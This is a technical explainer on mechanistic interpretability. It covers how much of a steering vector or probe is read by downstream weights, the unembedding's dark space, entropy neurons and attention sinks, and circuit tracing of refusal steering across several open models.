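For a random vector of length 1, the average of this quantity is $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/d$, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of dimensions. In the example, with $v$ scaled to length 1, the weighted sum is 9.7 and the random average is 48.9, so the reader responds to $v$ about a fifth as strongly as to a typical direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath reach the same weighting through statistics. Suppose someone tries to infer a steering vector from noisy logits, and $J$ maps small changes in the activation to changes in the logits. The information about the vector's component along a unit direction $u$ is then proportional to $\lVert Ju\rVert^2$. Components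 along weak directions are therefore harder to infer, but inference is impossible only along exact null directions.

The weighted sum doesn't produce an unread vector to test by intervention, and the strongest directions can dominate the sum. In the example, the first direction holds 1% of the vector's squared length but accounts for 41% of the response.

With a cut-off, it helps to report $\lVert W(I-P)v\rVert$, the length of the output that the supposedly unread part still produces. In the example, the whole vector produces an output of length 3.1. With $r=5$, the unread part alone produces an output of length 0.70, so it is hard to call that part unread. With $r=7$, the length falls to 0.05. This length is never greater than the first discarded singular value times the length of the unread part.

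### What a random vector scores

A read share means nothing without its chance level. A vector with a uniformly random direction has an expected read share of $r/d$. To see why, draw $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and treat them as a vector. The normal distribution has no preferred direction, so one can rotate the read subspace onto the first $r$ coordinates without changing anything. The read share is then

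$$\frac{z}{z+w},\qquad z = x_1^2+\dots+x_r^2,\quad w = x_{r+1}^2+\dots+x_d^2 .$$

Each of the $d$ squares contributes equally on average, which gives $r/d$. The full distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tfrac r2, \tfrac{d-r}2\big)$, which *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a combinatorics paper, proves from the fact that $z$ and $w$ are independent chi-squared variables. *Wilkinson's bus* (2019) points out that the same rotation argument covers any subspace of dimension $r$. The variance, which *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* gives for the same variable, is

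$$\frac{r(d-r)}{d^2(d/2+1)} .$$

For one value map in GPT-2 small, $r/d$ is 64/768, or 8.3%, and the read share of random directions has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of random directions have a read share between 6% and 11%. A share of 8% for a single head is therefore typical of a random direction and is not evidence that the head ignores the concept. A share of 95% is just as uninformative if the cut-off keeps 95% of the dimensions.

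In the ten-dimensional example, the chance levels for $r=5$, 7 and 9 are 50%, 70% and 90%, and the observed shares are 30%, 60% and 92%. With so few dimensions, the standard deviations are 12 to 20 percentage points, so none of the three shares differs clearly from chance.

The largest share expected by chance rises with the number of heads searched. A vector taken halfway through GPT-2 small has 216 query, key and value maps after it. If their shares were independent draws from the chance distribution, the largest would typically be between 12% and 13%. Someone who reports only the best-matching head should compare its share with that range instead of the 8% chance average for a single map.

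A random direction is also a lenient baseline. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the heads' subspaces overlap by about 12% on average, so a concept vector could exceed 8% just by lying among the directions that heads commonly use. A stricter comparison splits the examples into two groups at random, computes the difference in means between the groups, and repeats this many times. The resulting vectors come from the same activations as the concept vector but have nothing to do with the concept. The equivalent for a probe is retraining it on shuffled labels.

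### The same model in other coordinates

The procedure uses the ordinary dot product throughout, and so far nothing has justified that. Ignoring normalisation, one can re-express every activation as $h' = Ah$, for any invertible $A$, without changing the outputs, provided that the other objects change to match:

$$v' = Av,\qquad w' = A^{-\top}w,\qquad W' = WA^{-1},$$

where $v$ is a steering vector, $w$ is a probe and $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Then $W'v' = Wv$, and the probe gives every activation the same score as before. Venkatesh and Kurapath work this out for steering vectors and a single following layer.

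A change of coordinates keeps a steering vector in the null space, because $Wv = 0$ implies $W'v' = 0$. It also keeps a probe in the row space, because the rows of $W$ transform as probes do. But it can move a steering vector out of the row space or a probe out of the null space. Whether a steering vector has a direct effect on the reader is therefore a fact about the model, but the fraction of it that is read also depends on the coordinates.

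Take the reader $W = (1\;\;0)$ and the new coordinates $h' = (h_1,\,h_1+h_2)$, so that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W' = (1\;\;0).$$

Changing coordinates can change a vector's read share without changing what the reader computes. The steering vector $(1,-1)$ has a read part of $(1,0)$ and a read share of one half. In the new coordinates, the vector is $(1,0)$ and its read share is 1. The probe $(1,1)$ also starts with a share of one half, but it becomes $(0,1)$, with a share of zero. More generally, with $h' = (h_1,\,kh_1+h_2)$, the steering vector becomes $(1,k-1)$ and its share is $1/(1+(k-1)^2)$, so a suitable $k$ gives any share greater than 0 and up to 1.

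The split depends on the choice of inner product because many steering vectors change the reader's output by the same amount. In the original coordinates, $(1,t)$ raises the output by 1 for every $t$. The set of these vectors doesn't depend on the coordinates, but orthogonal projection selects the shortest one as the read part, and the inner product determines which one is shortest.

The problem is worse for readers that cover the whole stream, because their exact null space contains only the zero vector. The split then depends entirely on which singular values count as small, and the singular values change with $A$ too. For example, the reader $W$ with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0.01,-0.01)$ amplifies one direction a hundred times more than the perpendicular one. Setting $A = W$ turns this reader into the identity matrix, which amplifies every direction equally and so has no effective null space.

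Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raised this question about cosine similarity and projection in general. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, at the output, applying any invertible matrix $A$ to the representations leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged if the token vectors are transformed to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Splitting a vector likewise requires deciding which changes of coordinates should leave the result unchanged.

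### The length that RMSNorm computes

The best reply is that a real transformer doesn't allow every $A$. The divisor in RMSNorm is the activation's Euclidean length divided by $\sqrt d$. A rotation $Q$ (an orthogonal matrix, which may include a reflection) preserves this length, so with the gains folded into the readers,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = \frac{Qh}{\mathrm{rms}(Qh)} = \frac{Qh}{\mathrm{rms}(h)} = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h),$$

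and each reader can undo the rotation by using $WQ^\top$. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, relies on this identity. The shear in the two-dimensional example breaks it. It sends the activation $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 times as long, so the normalised input to the reader shrinks by that factor and the output changes. Apart from rotations, the only linear change of coordinates that RMSNorm tolerates is multiplying everything by one constant, which doesn't affect any read share.

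A rotation $Q$ transforms steering vectors and probes in the same way, since $Q^{-\top} = Q$. It changes the projection $P$ to $QPQ^\top$ and leaves the singular values, read shares and cosines unchanged. The Euclidean split therefore gives the same result in every set of coordinates in which the model keeps its standard form.

*KroQuant* (2026) checked the symmetry numerically with a random 64-dimensional rotation. Rotating, normalising and rotating back changed the output of RMSNorm by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error, but changed the output of LayerNorm by up to 0.92. LayerNorm lacks the symmetry because it removes the component along the all-ones direction, and a general rotation moves that direction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) restores the symmetry by treating the centring as a separate step before an RMSNorm. So for GPT-2, one should centre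 the concept vector before computing its read share, because otherwise the component that LayerNorm removes counts towards the unread part.

*QuaRot* (2024) makes explicit that the argument requires folding in the gains, because a rotation doesn't commute with rescaling individual coordinates. The read share also depends on where one records the activations. In the earlier example, gains of 3 and 1 turn the stored reader $(1\;\;1)$ into $(3\;\;1)$, so a steering vector $(1,0)$ in the residual stream has a read share of 0.9. After the gains, the same vector is $(3,0)$, the reader is $(1\;\;1)$ and the share is 0.5. Some software records activations after the normalisation step. A vector recorded there needs converting back before the split, because there is no special reason to use RMSNorm's length for vectors that the model has already normalised.

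The reply gives the Euclidean split a definite meaning. The read part is the shortest vector that pushes the reader as $v$ does, and its length is in the same units as the divisor in the normalisation step. Adding $v$ to an activation $h$ changes the squared length by $2h^\top v + \lVert v\rVert^2$. When $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, the read share is the fraction of this change that comes from the read part. The rest comes from the unread part, which doesn't push the reader. This doesn't show that Euclidean length is the right way to measure concepts, since the normalisation step uses one number per activation and a researcher may care about something else.

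In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure distance by how much the output probabilities change. Adding a multiple of a probe to an activation is the shortest edit, in Euclidean length, that reaches a given probe score. They call adding a probe to an activation a type mismatch, because a probe is not a displacement. They prove that the edit that reaches the score with the least change in the output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead adds the probe to the probability-weighted average of the token vectors. Their result covers only activations that feed directly into a softmax. Their distance also doesn't help split a vector, because directions that don't affect the output have zero length under it, so the unread part would always measure zero.

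Another candidate is to rescale the activations so that the noise within each class is equal in all directions. With $\Sigma$ for the within-class covariance, and with all the reader's directions kept, the read share of the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ becomes

$$\frac{(W\Delta\mu)^\top(W\Sigma W^\top)^{-1}(W\Delta\mu)}{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}.$$

The denominator is the squared distance between the class means, in units of the noise, and the numerator is the same quantity for the reader's output. The ratio is therefore the fraction of the separation between the classes that remains in the reader's output.

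In the two-dimensional example, if the coordinates have within-class variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of −1, then $h' = (h_1,\,h_1+h_2)$ is the rescaling that equalises the noise. The share of 1 for $\Delta\mu = (1,-1)$ means that the first coordinate alone separates the classes as well as both coordinates together. The Euclidean share of one half is also correct, since half of the vector's squared length lies where the reader doesn't respond. The Euclidean version is more relevant for predicting what steering does to a reader, because the length of the push affects the divisor. The noise-scaled version is better for measuring how much of a detectable concept reaches the reader, although estimating $\Sigma$ in a stream with thousands of dimensions takes many activations.

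## Splitting against the unembedding matrix

The unembedding is the best-studied reader, partly because its outputs are easy to interpret. Each row of its read matrix gives the logit of one token, so the read part of a concept vector shows which tokens the vector directly promotes. The unread part has little direct effect on the logits, but changing it can make a model less confident or stop it from using the text in its prompt.

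### From null space to dark space

A vector in the exact null space of the unembedding matrix must be perpendicular to every token's row. LLaMA-2 7B has 32,000 rows in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If 4,096 of those rows are linearly independent, only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all. Gupta (2026), in the self-published manuscript *Liar, Liar*, points out that randomly initialised rows meet this condition with probability one, and adds that the released models still have full rank after training. GPT-2 has one exception, the all-ones direction that LayerNorm removes.

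A vector that raises every logit equally also has no effect on the prediction, because the softmax cancels the shift. Stolfo and colleagues therefore subtract the average row of the unembedding from every row, and *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also removes this shared shift. Without that step, a direction that mostly raises all logits together can have a large singular value even though it hardly changes the prediction. Centring the rows rarely creates an exact null direction, because a vector would have to raise tens of thousands of logits by the same amount.

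In practice, then, the null space of the unembedding is approximate. In GPT-2 small, it consists of the 12 directions beyond the sharp drop near the 755th singular value. With the centring folded in, one of the 12 is the all-ones direction, and the unembedding passes the other 11 only very weakly. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is responsible, because it encourages redundant storage of information, which would make the rows of the unembedding nearly linearly dependent.

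Cancedda defines the dark space as the span of the 5% of right singular vectors with the smallest singular values, which covers 256 of the 5,120 dimensions in LLaMA-2 13B. The name comes from dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly.

The definition fixes the dark space's number of directions, not a singular value, so the unembedding matrix can read the dark space much more weakly in one model than in another. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) measured this in the final layer of two models with 4,096-dimensional streams. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dark part made up 58% of the activation's length and produced 25% of the length of the logit vector. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77% and 11%. If these are ratios of lengths, Qwen's unembedding amplifies the rest of the activation about eleven times as strongly as the dark part, but Llama's does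 so only about three times as strongly, so calling Llama's dark part unread is an exaggeration.

Squaring 58% and 77% gives unread shares of 34% and 59%, whereas a random vector would have one of 5%.

### Rescaling the logits

An unread vector still acts on the logits through the divisor in the final normalisation. Suppose the activation that enters this step has a read part of length 6 and an unread part of length 8, and the unembedding sends the unread part exactly to zero. The two parts are perpendicular, so the activation has length $\sqrt{36+64} = 10$. Doubling the unread part raises the length to

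$$\sqrt{6^2+16^2} = \sqrt{292} \approx 17.1 .$$

The product $Wh$ is the same as before, but RMSNorm now divides it by a number 1.71 times as large, so every logit falls to $10/17.1$, or about 59%, of its old value.

The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities move closer together. With only two tokens and a gap of 4 between their logits, the likelier one has a probability of 98%. After the change, the gap is 2.3 and the probability is 91%. Deleting the unread part instead reduces the length to 6, which widens the gap to 6.7 and raises the probability to 99.9%. In a LayerNorm model, the learned bias adds a constant to each logit after the division, so that constant does not shrink with the rest of the logit.

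The size of the effect depends on what the activation already contains. An unread vector of length 8 that is perpendicular to the existing unread part would raise the total length only to 12.8 and leave the logits at 78% of their original size. A vector pointing opposite to the existing unread part would shorten the activation and make the model more confident.

This seems to conflict with a proposition in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) that a change $\delta$ in directions with negligible readout moves the output distribution only slightly, however large $\delta$ is. But the proposition treats the output as $Wh$, which leaves out the divisor. Its bound on $\lVert W\delta\rVert$ is also proportional to the length of $\delta$, so a long enough $\delta$ can move the logits noticeably unless $W$ sends it exactly to zero.

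### Entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in trained models that work mainly by changing this divisor. They searched the last MLP because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Each neuron there adds a multiple of one fixed vector, its output weights, to the stream. A few neurons in GPT-2 small had unusually large output weights that shifted nearly all logits by similar amounts. This was surprising because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that did nothing. Comparing these output weights with the singular vectors of the unembedding showed that the neurons write almost entirely into its effective null space. They are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

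To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token). They did this both with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and with it frozen, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a large part of the change in loss, and for some nearly all of it.

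The normalisation accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. A last-layer neuron can affect the output only through the normalisation or by changing the logits directly, so most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma must come from direct changes to the logits.

In GPT-2 small, one of the strongest entropy neurons seems to act as a hedge. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average, the loss improved slightly where the model was right and got much worse where the model was confidently wrong. They also gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. The neuron becomes more active during the copy, which a model can predict with near certainty. Capping the neuron there cut the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, the attention heads that continue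 repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation during the copy fell almost to its level on the first 100 tokens.

This matters when researchers score steering by probabilities, because a steering vector with a large part that the unembedding matrix doesn't read can change an answer's probability without favouring that answer over any other. Freezing the divisor during the test, as Stolfo and colleagues did, separates this effect from the vector's direct effect on the logits.

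### Autoencoder latents in the null space

Some directions in the effective null space don't affect confidence. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the length of each latent's input weight vector lay in the 10 weakest directions of the unembedding, using an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B.

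The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Three quarters of the remaining latents were dense (active on more than 10% of tokens), and these made up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE. So the model seems to use the weakest directions on many tokens. But the threshold is low, since a fraction of 0.2 by length is only 4% of the squared length, and a latent just above it still lies mostly outside the null space.

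For each latent above 0.3, Sun and colleagues held the activation's component along the latent's output direction constant and recorded how the entropy changed. They did the same for 50 random latents as a baseline. Some null-space latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 stood out, and its effect shrank when they froze the RMSNorm divisor, as the entropy-neuron account predicts. Other null-space latents had almost no effect.

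Sun and colleagues speculate that some of the latter track the attention sink, a signal that earlier work had traced to the same part of the stream. If so, the signal would serve no further purpose by the last layer, because no attention heads remain to read it.

### Attention sinks

The attention sink involves components that read the residual stream, other than the unembedding. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and many models learn to put the surplus attention on the first token, which serves as the sink.

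Cancedda expected models to keep long-range information in the dark space, where it would not interfere with the next prediction, but in LLaMA-2 13B he found the attention sink there. The early MLP that adds a very long vector to the first token's activation writes it almost entirely into the dark space, and it stays there until the last few layers erase it. MLPs in the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions do the same.

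He tested the role of the dark space by deleting parts of the stream and measuring the loss on 405 English prompts. He kept only the strongest few of his 20 bands of singular vectors, then added the others back one at a time. When he filtered the output of the early MLP this way, the loss stayed high until he restored the last band. The 5% of directions that the unembedding reads least were therefore essential to what this MLP does.

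That experiment does not show which tokens depend on the dark space, so Cancedda exchanged the filtered components between prompts instead of deleting them. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same in every prompt and the exchange leaves it unchanged. Every other token receives components from the wrong text. Under this exchange, the sudden improvement at the last band disappeared, but it returned when he filtered only the first token. This suggests that the loss depended on the dark space mainly through the attention sink.

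Cancedda then kept the dark band after layer 12 but deleted the five bands just above it, which make up a quarter of all directions. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. When the model generated text, removing what lay in the weakest 10% of both the embedding and the unembedding after layer 3 turned a continuation about grizzly bears into strings of letters and numbers. The text stayed coherent when a filter removed the same fraction of directions but spared the sink.

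The part of a vector that the unembedding doesn't read can still control where dozens of heads attend. The sink rarely contaminates a steering vector computed as a difference of means, because the first token's activation is the same in both classes and cancels. But adding a vector that has a dark component to every position also changes the sink, which a researcher can avoid by skipping the first token. Cancedda studied only base LLaMA-2 models, and sinks may form differently in other models.

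### Reliance on the prompt

Kuleshova and colleagues studied what the dark space does at every token except the first, which they left untouched. Their results partly revive Cancedda's original hypothesis.

They first tested copying, using a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string again, which a model normally copies almost perfectly. In four consecutive layers, they exchanged the dark components of different inputs at the same position, then rescaled each activation to its old length so that the divisor could not explain the result. In Qwen3-8B, exchanges that started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%. As a control, they made the exchange in a subspace from the middle of the spectrum, large enough to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and copying stayed largely intact. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less accuracy than Qwen3-8B,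 but still more than under the control.

The second experiment tested whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. In two question sets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, a passage gives a false answer, and Kuleshova and colleagues counted how often the model gave that answer a higher probability than its own. Three other sets have no passage, and the model must recall facts such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. This time the researchers shuffled the dark components among the tokens of a single prompt. The table gives the share of questions on which the model gave the target answer the higher probability when they shuffled these components in layers 20 to 23.

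| Question set | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Dark shuffled | Control shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Dark shuffled | Control shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
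| Celebrity (memory) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark components nearly eliminated the model's reliance on the passage in NQ-Swap but did not affect its memory. The control had roughly the opposite effect, though it took 2,648 directions to match the damage that 205 dark ones did to ordinary text. The remembered answer became more likely, but an unrelated plausible answer did too, by almost the same amount. Llama shows the same pattern much more weakly.

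On NQ-Swap, part of the effect comes from the very weakest directions, not only from the strongest of the 5%. Shuffling just the 32 weakest, less than 1% of the stream, lowered Qwen's score to 0.76, and shuffling the 64 weakest lowered it to 0.63. These smaller cuts have a weaker effect than the full 5%, and on ConflictQA, shuffling 32 directions had no effect.

A more serious doubt concerns how the effect arises. Cancedda noticed that a few tokens besides the first also attract a lot of attention and, from about layer 13, have unusually large dark components, but he could not establish whether they are additional sinks. If they are, shuffling dark components between tokens would move the sinks to the wrong places, which could account for some of the lost reliance on the passage. Another experiment by Kuleshova and colleagues is less open to this doubt because it moves nothing between tokens.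 Strengthening the dark component relative to the rest of the activation made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it made them follow it less. In Llama, the gain peaked at a modest strength and then declined. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the dark directions influence attention heads, but they have not identified the circuit.

They also use the dark fraction of an activation's length to detect summaries and answers that the source text does not support. On question answering with Llama-2-7B, a low dark fraction identified unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that a random unsupported answer ranked above a random supported one 72% of the time. The same measure computed with equally large subspaces from the middle of the spectrum or in random directions scored 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The dark fraction of a single activation can therefore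 be informative, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Removing only chosen words

A steering vector for honesty might work because later layers use it, or simply because it raises the logit of "true" and lowers that of "lie". Gupta's manuscript describes a test for the second possibility and what each explanation predicts, but reports no experimental results.

The test replaces the full unembedding with the rows for a chosen set of $k$ tokens. If $A$ is the matrix of those rows and $A^+$ its pseudoinverse, the projected steering vector is

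$$v_\perp = v - A^+Av .$$

The vector $v_\perp$ is the exact unread part of $v$ when $A$ is the read matrix. It needs no cut-off, because the $k$ rows of $A$ leave a null space of at least $d-k$ dimensions. The researcher steers once with $v$ and once with $v_\perp$, then divides the second change in behaviour by the first. A ratio near 0 would suggest that $v$ worked by promoting the chosen words directly, while a ratio near 1 would suggest that its effect came through later layers.

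A milder version removes only the difference between two groups of words. Suppose the row for "true" is $(1,0,0)$, the row for "lie" is $(0,1,0)$, and $v = (3,1,2)$. Removing both rows leaves $(0,0,2)$, which changes neither logit. Removing only the difference $(1,-1,0)$ leaves $(2,2,2)$, which raises both logits by 2 and so no longer favours either word.

Gupta also corrects the rows for the final normalisation. For a small push in an RMSNorm model, the matrix that gives the change in the logits is

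$$\widetilde W = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\,W\left(I-\frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the activation just before the final normalisation and $W$ already includes the gains. The term in brackets accounts for the change in the divisor. It also makes the rows depend on the prompt, so a vector that has no direct effect on the chosen words in one prompt may have some in another. The formula becomes inaccurate for strong pushes. In the example with lengths 6 and 8, it predicts that doubling the unread part lowers the logits by 64%, but they fall by only 41%.

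The ratio would be hard to interpret. Later layers also read the piece that the projection removes, so a low ratio is compatible with an effect that came mostly through them. A high ratio is also ambiguous, because $v_\perp$ can still promote synonyms or words in other languages that the researcher left off the list. Gupta proposes repeating the test with several lists and checking that the ratio is stable. It would also help to remove the rows of equally many unrelated tokens for comparison. Removing fifty rows takes away only about 1% of the squared length of a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional stream, so if removing fifty honesty words weakened the steering much more than removing fifty unrelated ones, the words themselves would be the likely reason.

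## Splitting against attention and MLP weights

A steering vector added halfway through a model passes dozens of attention heads and MLPs before it reaches the unembedding. Splitting the vector against one component's weights is useful only if the steering works through that component. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the components that matter when steering refusal (declining to answer a request). In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, they found that the vectors act mainly through value maps and MLPs and depend little on attention scores.

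### Tracing a steering vector

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by copying its activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how much the output changes. The two runs usually use different prompts. Cheng and colleagues gave both runs the same text and steered only one of them, so every difference between the runs came from the steering vector.

They treated the model as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Each head has separate edges into its queries, keys and values. The measure $m$ is the logit of the steered model's top next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top next token. A refusal takes many tokens, so they ran both models over a whole response and scored every position where the top tokens differed.

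Qwen has 195,865 edges after the steering layer, too many to patch one at a time. Cheng and colleagues estimated the effect of each edge as

$$\Delta a^\top\left(\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}\bigg|_{\text{strength } i}\right),$$

where $\Delta a$ is the change that steering makes to the earlier component's output and $x$ is the later component's input. The gradient gives the effect on $m$ of a small change in $x$. Since the gradient itself changes as the steering gets stronger, they averaged it over ten strengths between zero and full.

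They then built circuits from the highest-scoring edges. To test a circuit, they steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and measured what fraction of the shift in $m$ remained. About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to keep 85% of the shift. The other edges alone produced almost none of the shift.

Few of the top edges in each circuit (roughly the top tenth) enter queries or keys. Queries receive at most 1% of these edges in Gemma and 5–9% in Llama and Qwen, while keys receive less than 2% in every model. Values receive 12–33% and MLPs about half, although edges into MLPs make up only 2–7% of all candidate edges. The remaining top edges go directly to the unembedding.

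Queries do appear among the weaker edges. About a third of all the edges in the Llama and Qwen circuits enter queries, which is less than the share among available edges. That share is more than half because these models have several query maps for every key or value map.

### Different vectors, overlapping circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining a refusal vector for Gemma and Llama. The first vector was the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. They trained the second to make responses with the desired behaviour more likely, and the third to make those responses more likely than matching responses without it. The raw cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

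The circuits were much more alike. Cheng and colleagues divided the number of edges two circuits share by the size of the smaller circuit, and found an overlap of about 90% or more for every pair of vectors, even when the circuits differed in size. The largest circuits in this comparison contained less than 15% of the available edges, so choosing edges at random would have given an overlap below 15%. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

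The overlap is consistent with the three vectors having nearly the same read parts and differing mostly in directions that later components ignore, but it doesn't establish this. An edge can be important for two vectors that push the component at its end in different directions. The score also multiplies the change in activation by a gradient that depends on how the model chooses between refusing and answering, and this choice is the same for all three vectors. Even vectors with different read parts could therefore produce similar rankings of edges.

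The vectors were not independent either. Cheng and colleagues added all three at the same layer, and they trained the two learned vectors partly on responses produced by steering with the difference-in-means vector, so those two were partly trained to reproduce its effect.

A separate experiment gives some support to a shared read part. Cheng and colleagues kept the coordinates of each vector where $m$ had the largest average gradient and set the rest to zero. They could remove about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen without losing most of the steering effect. The coordinates kept for the three vectors overlapped more than expected by chance. But removing 40% at random also did little harm in Gemma, so the information is partly redundant. Rotating the stream would also change this result, though it would not change a read share.

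### The steering value vector

To find out what a head does with a steering vector, Cheng and colleagues passed the vector through the head's value and output maps. Suppose the steering adds $\alpha s$ to the activation $h_j$ at every position $j$. Let $r_j$ be the divisor that RMSNorm computes from the steered activation, and $A_{ij}$ the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. With the gains folded into $W_V$, the head's output at position $i$ is

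$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\frac{h_j+\alpha s}{r_j}
= \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\,W_OW_Vh_j \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_j\frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)W_OW_Vs .$$

The last term contains the steering value vector, $W_OW_Vs$. The prompt affects only the number in brackets, which is always positive. Each head therefore adds the same direction to the stream at every position of every prompt, in varying amounts. Gemma 2 also normalises the attention block's output before adding it to the stream, which multiplies the coordinates of the steering value vector by a second set of gains.

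The steering value vector depends only on the part of $s$ that the value map reads, because $W_V$ sends the rest to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value map has 128 rows and the stream has 3,072 dimensions, so a random vector would have a read share of about 4%. A head that reads this little of $s$ can still have a large effect if $W_OW_V$ strongly amplifies that part.

The formula isolates the vector's direct effect on the head. Steering also changes the first term, because it changes the divisors and may change the attention weights. In layers after the one where the vector enters, $h_j$ also includes what earlier components added in response to the steering.

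Cheng and colleagues interpreted these vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the unembedding and lists the tokens with the highest logits. On its own, the Gemma vector trained on desired responses gave unrelated fragments such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". Passing it through one head in layer 16 gave tokens including "prohibition" and "forbidding", and passing it through a head in layer 22 gave "integrity" and "honesty". In Llama, the difference in means also gave unintelligible tokens until it passed through individual heads.

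The layer-16 head gave words for forbidding with all three vectors, but the results from other heads depended on the vector. A head in layer 25 gave harm-related words for the difference in means and for the vector trained on matched responses, but none in the top 100 for the third vector. A head in layer 17 seemed to work against the steering. It had a large negative importance score, and its steering value vector gave harm-related words only after Cheng and colleagues reversed its sign.

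These lists look cleaner than the full output because Cheng and colleagues picked the displayed tokens from the top 20. The full list for another layer-17 head contains "never" and "malignant", but also "ciudad" and "jButton". If a head gives the same words with every vector, a simpler explanation may be that $W_OW_V$ has one dominant singular value. Almost any input then produces an output along the same line, varying only in sign and length. Passing random vectors through the same head would show whether words about forbidding come from the refusal vector or from the head.

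### Freezing the attention scores

Importance scores are estimates, so Cheng and colleagues also removed whole types of effect while steering the model with the difference-in-means vector. They froze the attention scores by running the unsteered model at each generation step, saving its attention weights, and using them in a steered run on the same text. They froze the values in the same way. In a narrower test, they subtracted the steering vector only at the input to the value maps, which removes the steering value vectors. In another, they subtracted it only at the input to the MLPs.

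The table shows how often the steered models refused harmless requests. Without steering, the models refused at most 1% of these. The last column gives the loss of performance, averaged over the three models and over steering towards and away from refusal.

| What Cheng and colleagues removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| All changes to attention scores | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
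| All changes to values | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00% |
| Steering value vectors only | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00% |
| Direct effect on MLPs only | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17% |

The small loss in the second row is more striking because freezing the scores removes both direct and indirect effects, including any change in attention caused by an earlier MLP. The two narrower tests remove only direct effects, yet their losses are more than five times as large. The loss from freezing the scores is an average, and it was larger for Llama (11% in one direction and 15% in the other) than for Gemma (3% and 6%).

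The experiment doesn't rule out an effect through the text. The saved attention weights come from an unsteered model that reads what the steered model has written so far, so once the response begins with an apology, the unsteered model attends to that apology too.

When steering shifts every key equally, the softmax cancels most of the effect, at least without rotary embeddings. Cheng and colleagues' result indicates that refusal steering barely depends on its effect through the queries either.

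*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a vector added just before a model's last block and trained by reinforcement learning to raise accuracy on maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the vector after the block's attention layer instead of before it kept over half of the accuracy gain. Passing the vector through a single value map as well restored the rest, while passing it through any single query or key map had little effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single map or head accounted for the rest. Sinii and colleagues suggest that several heads contribute to it together.

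### Removing the parts that divert attention

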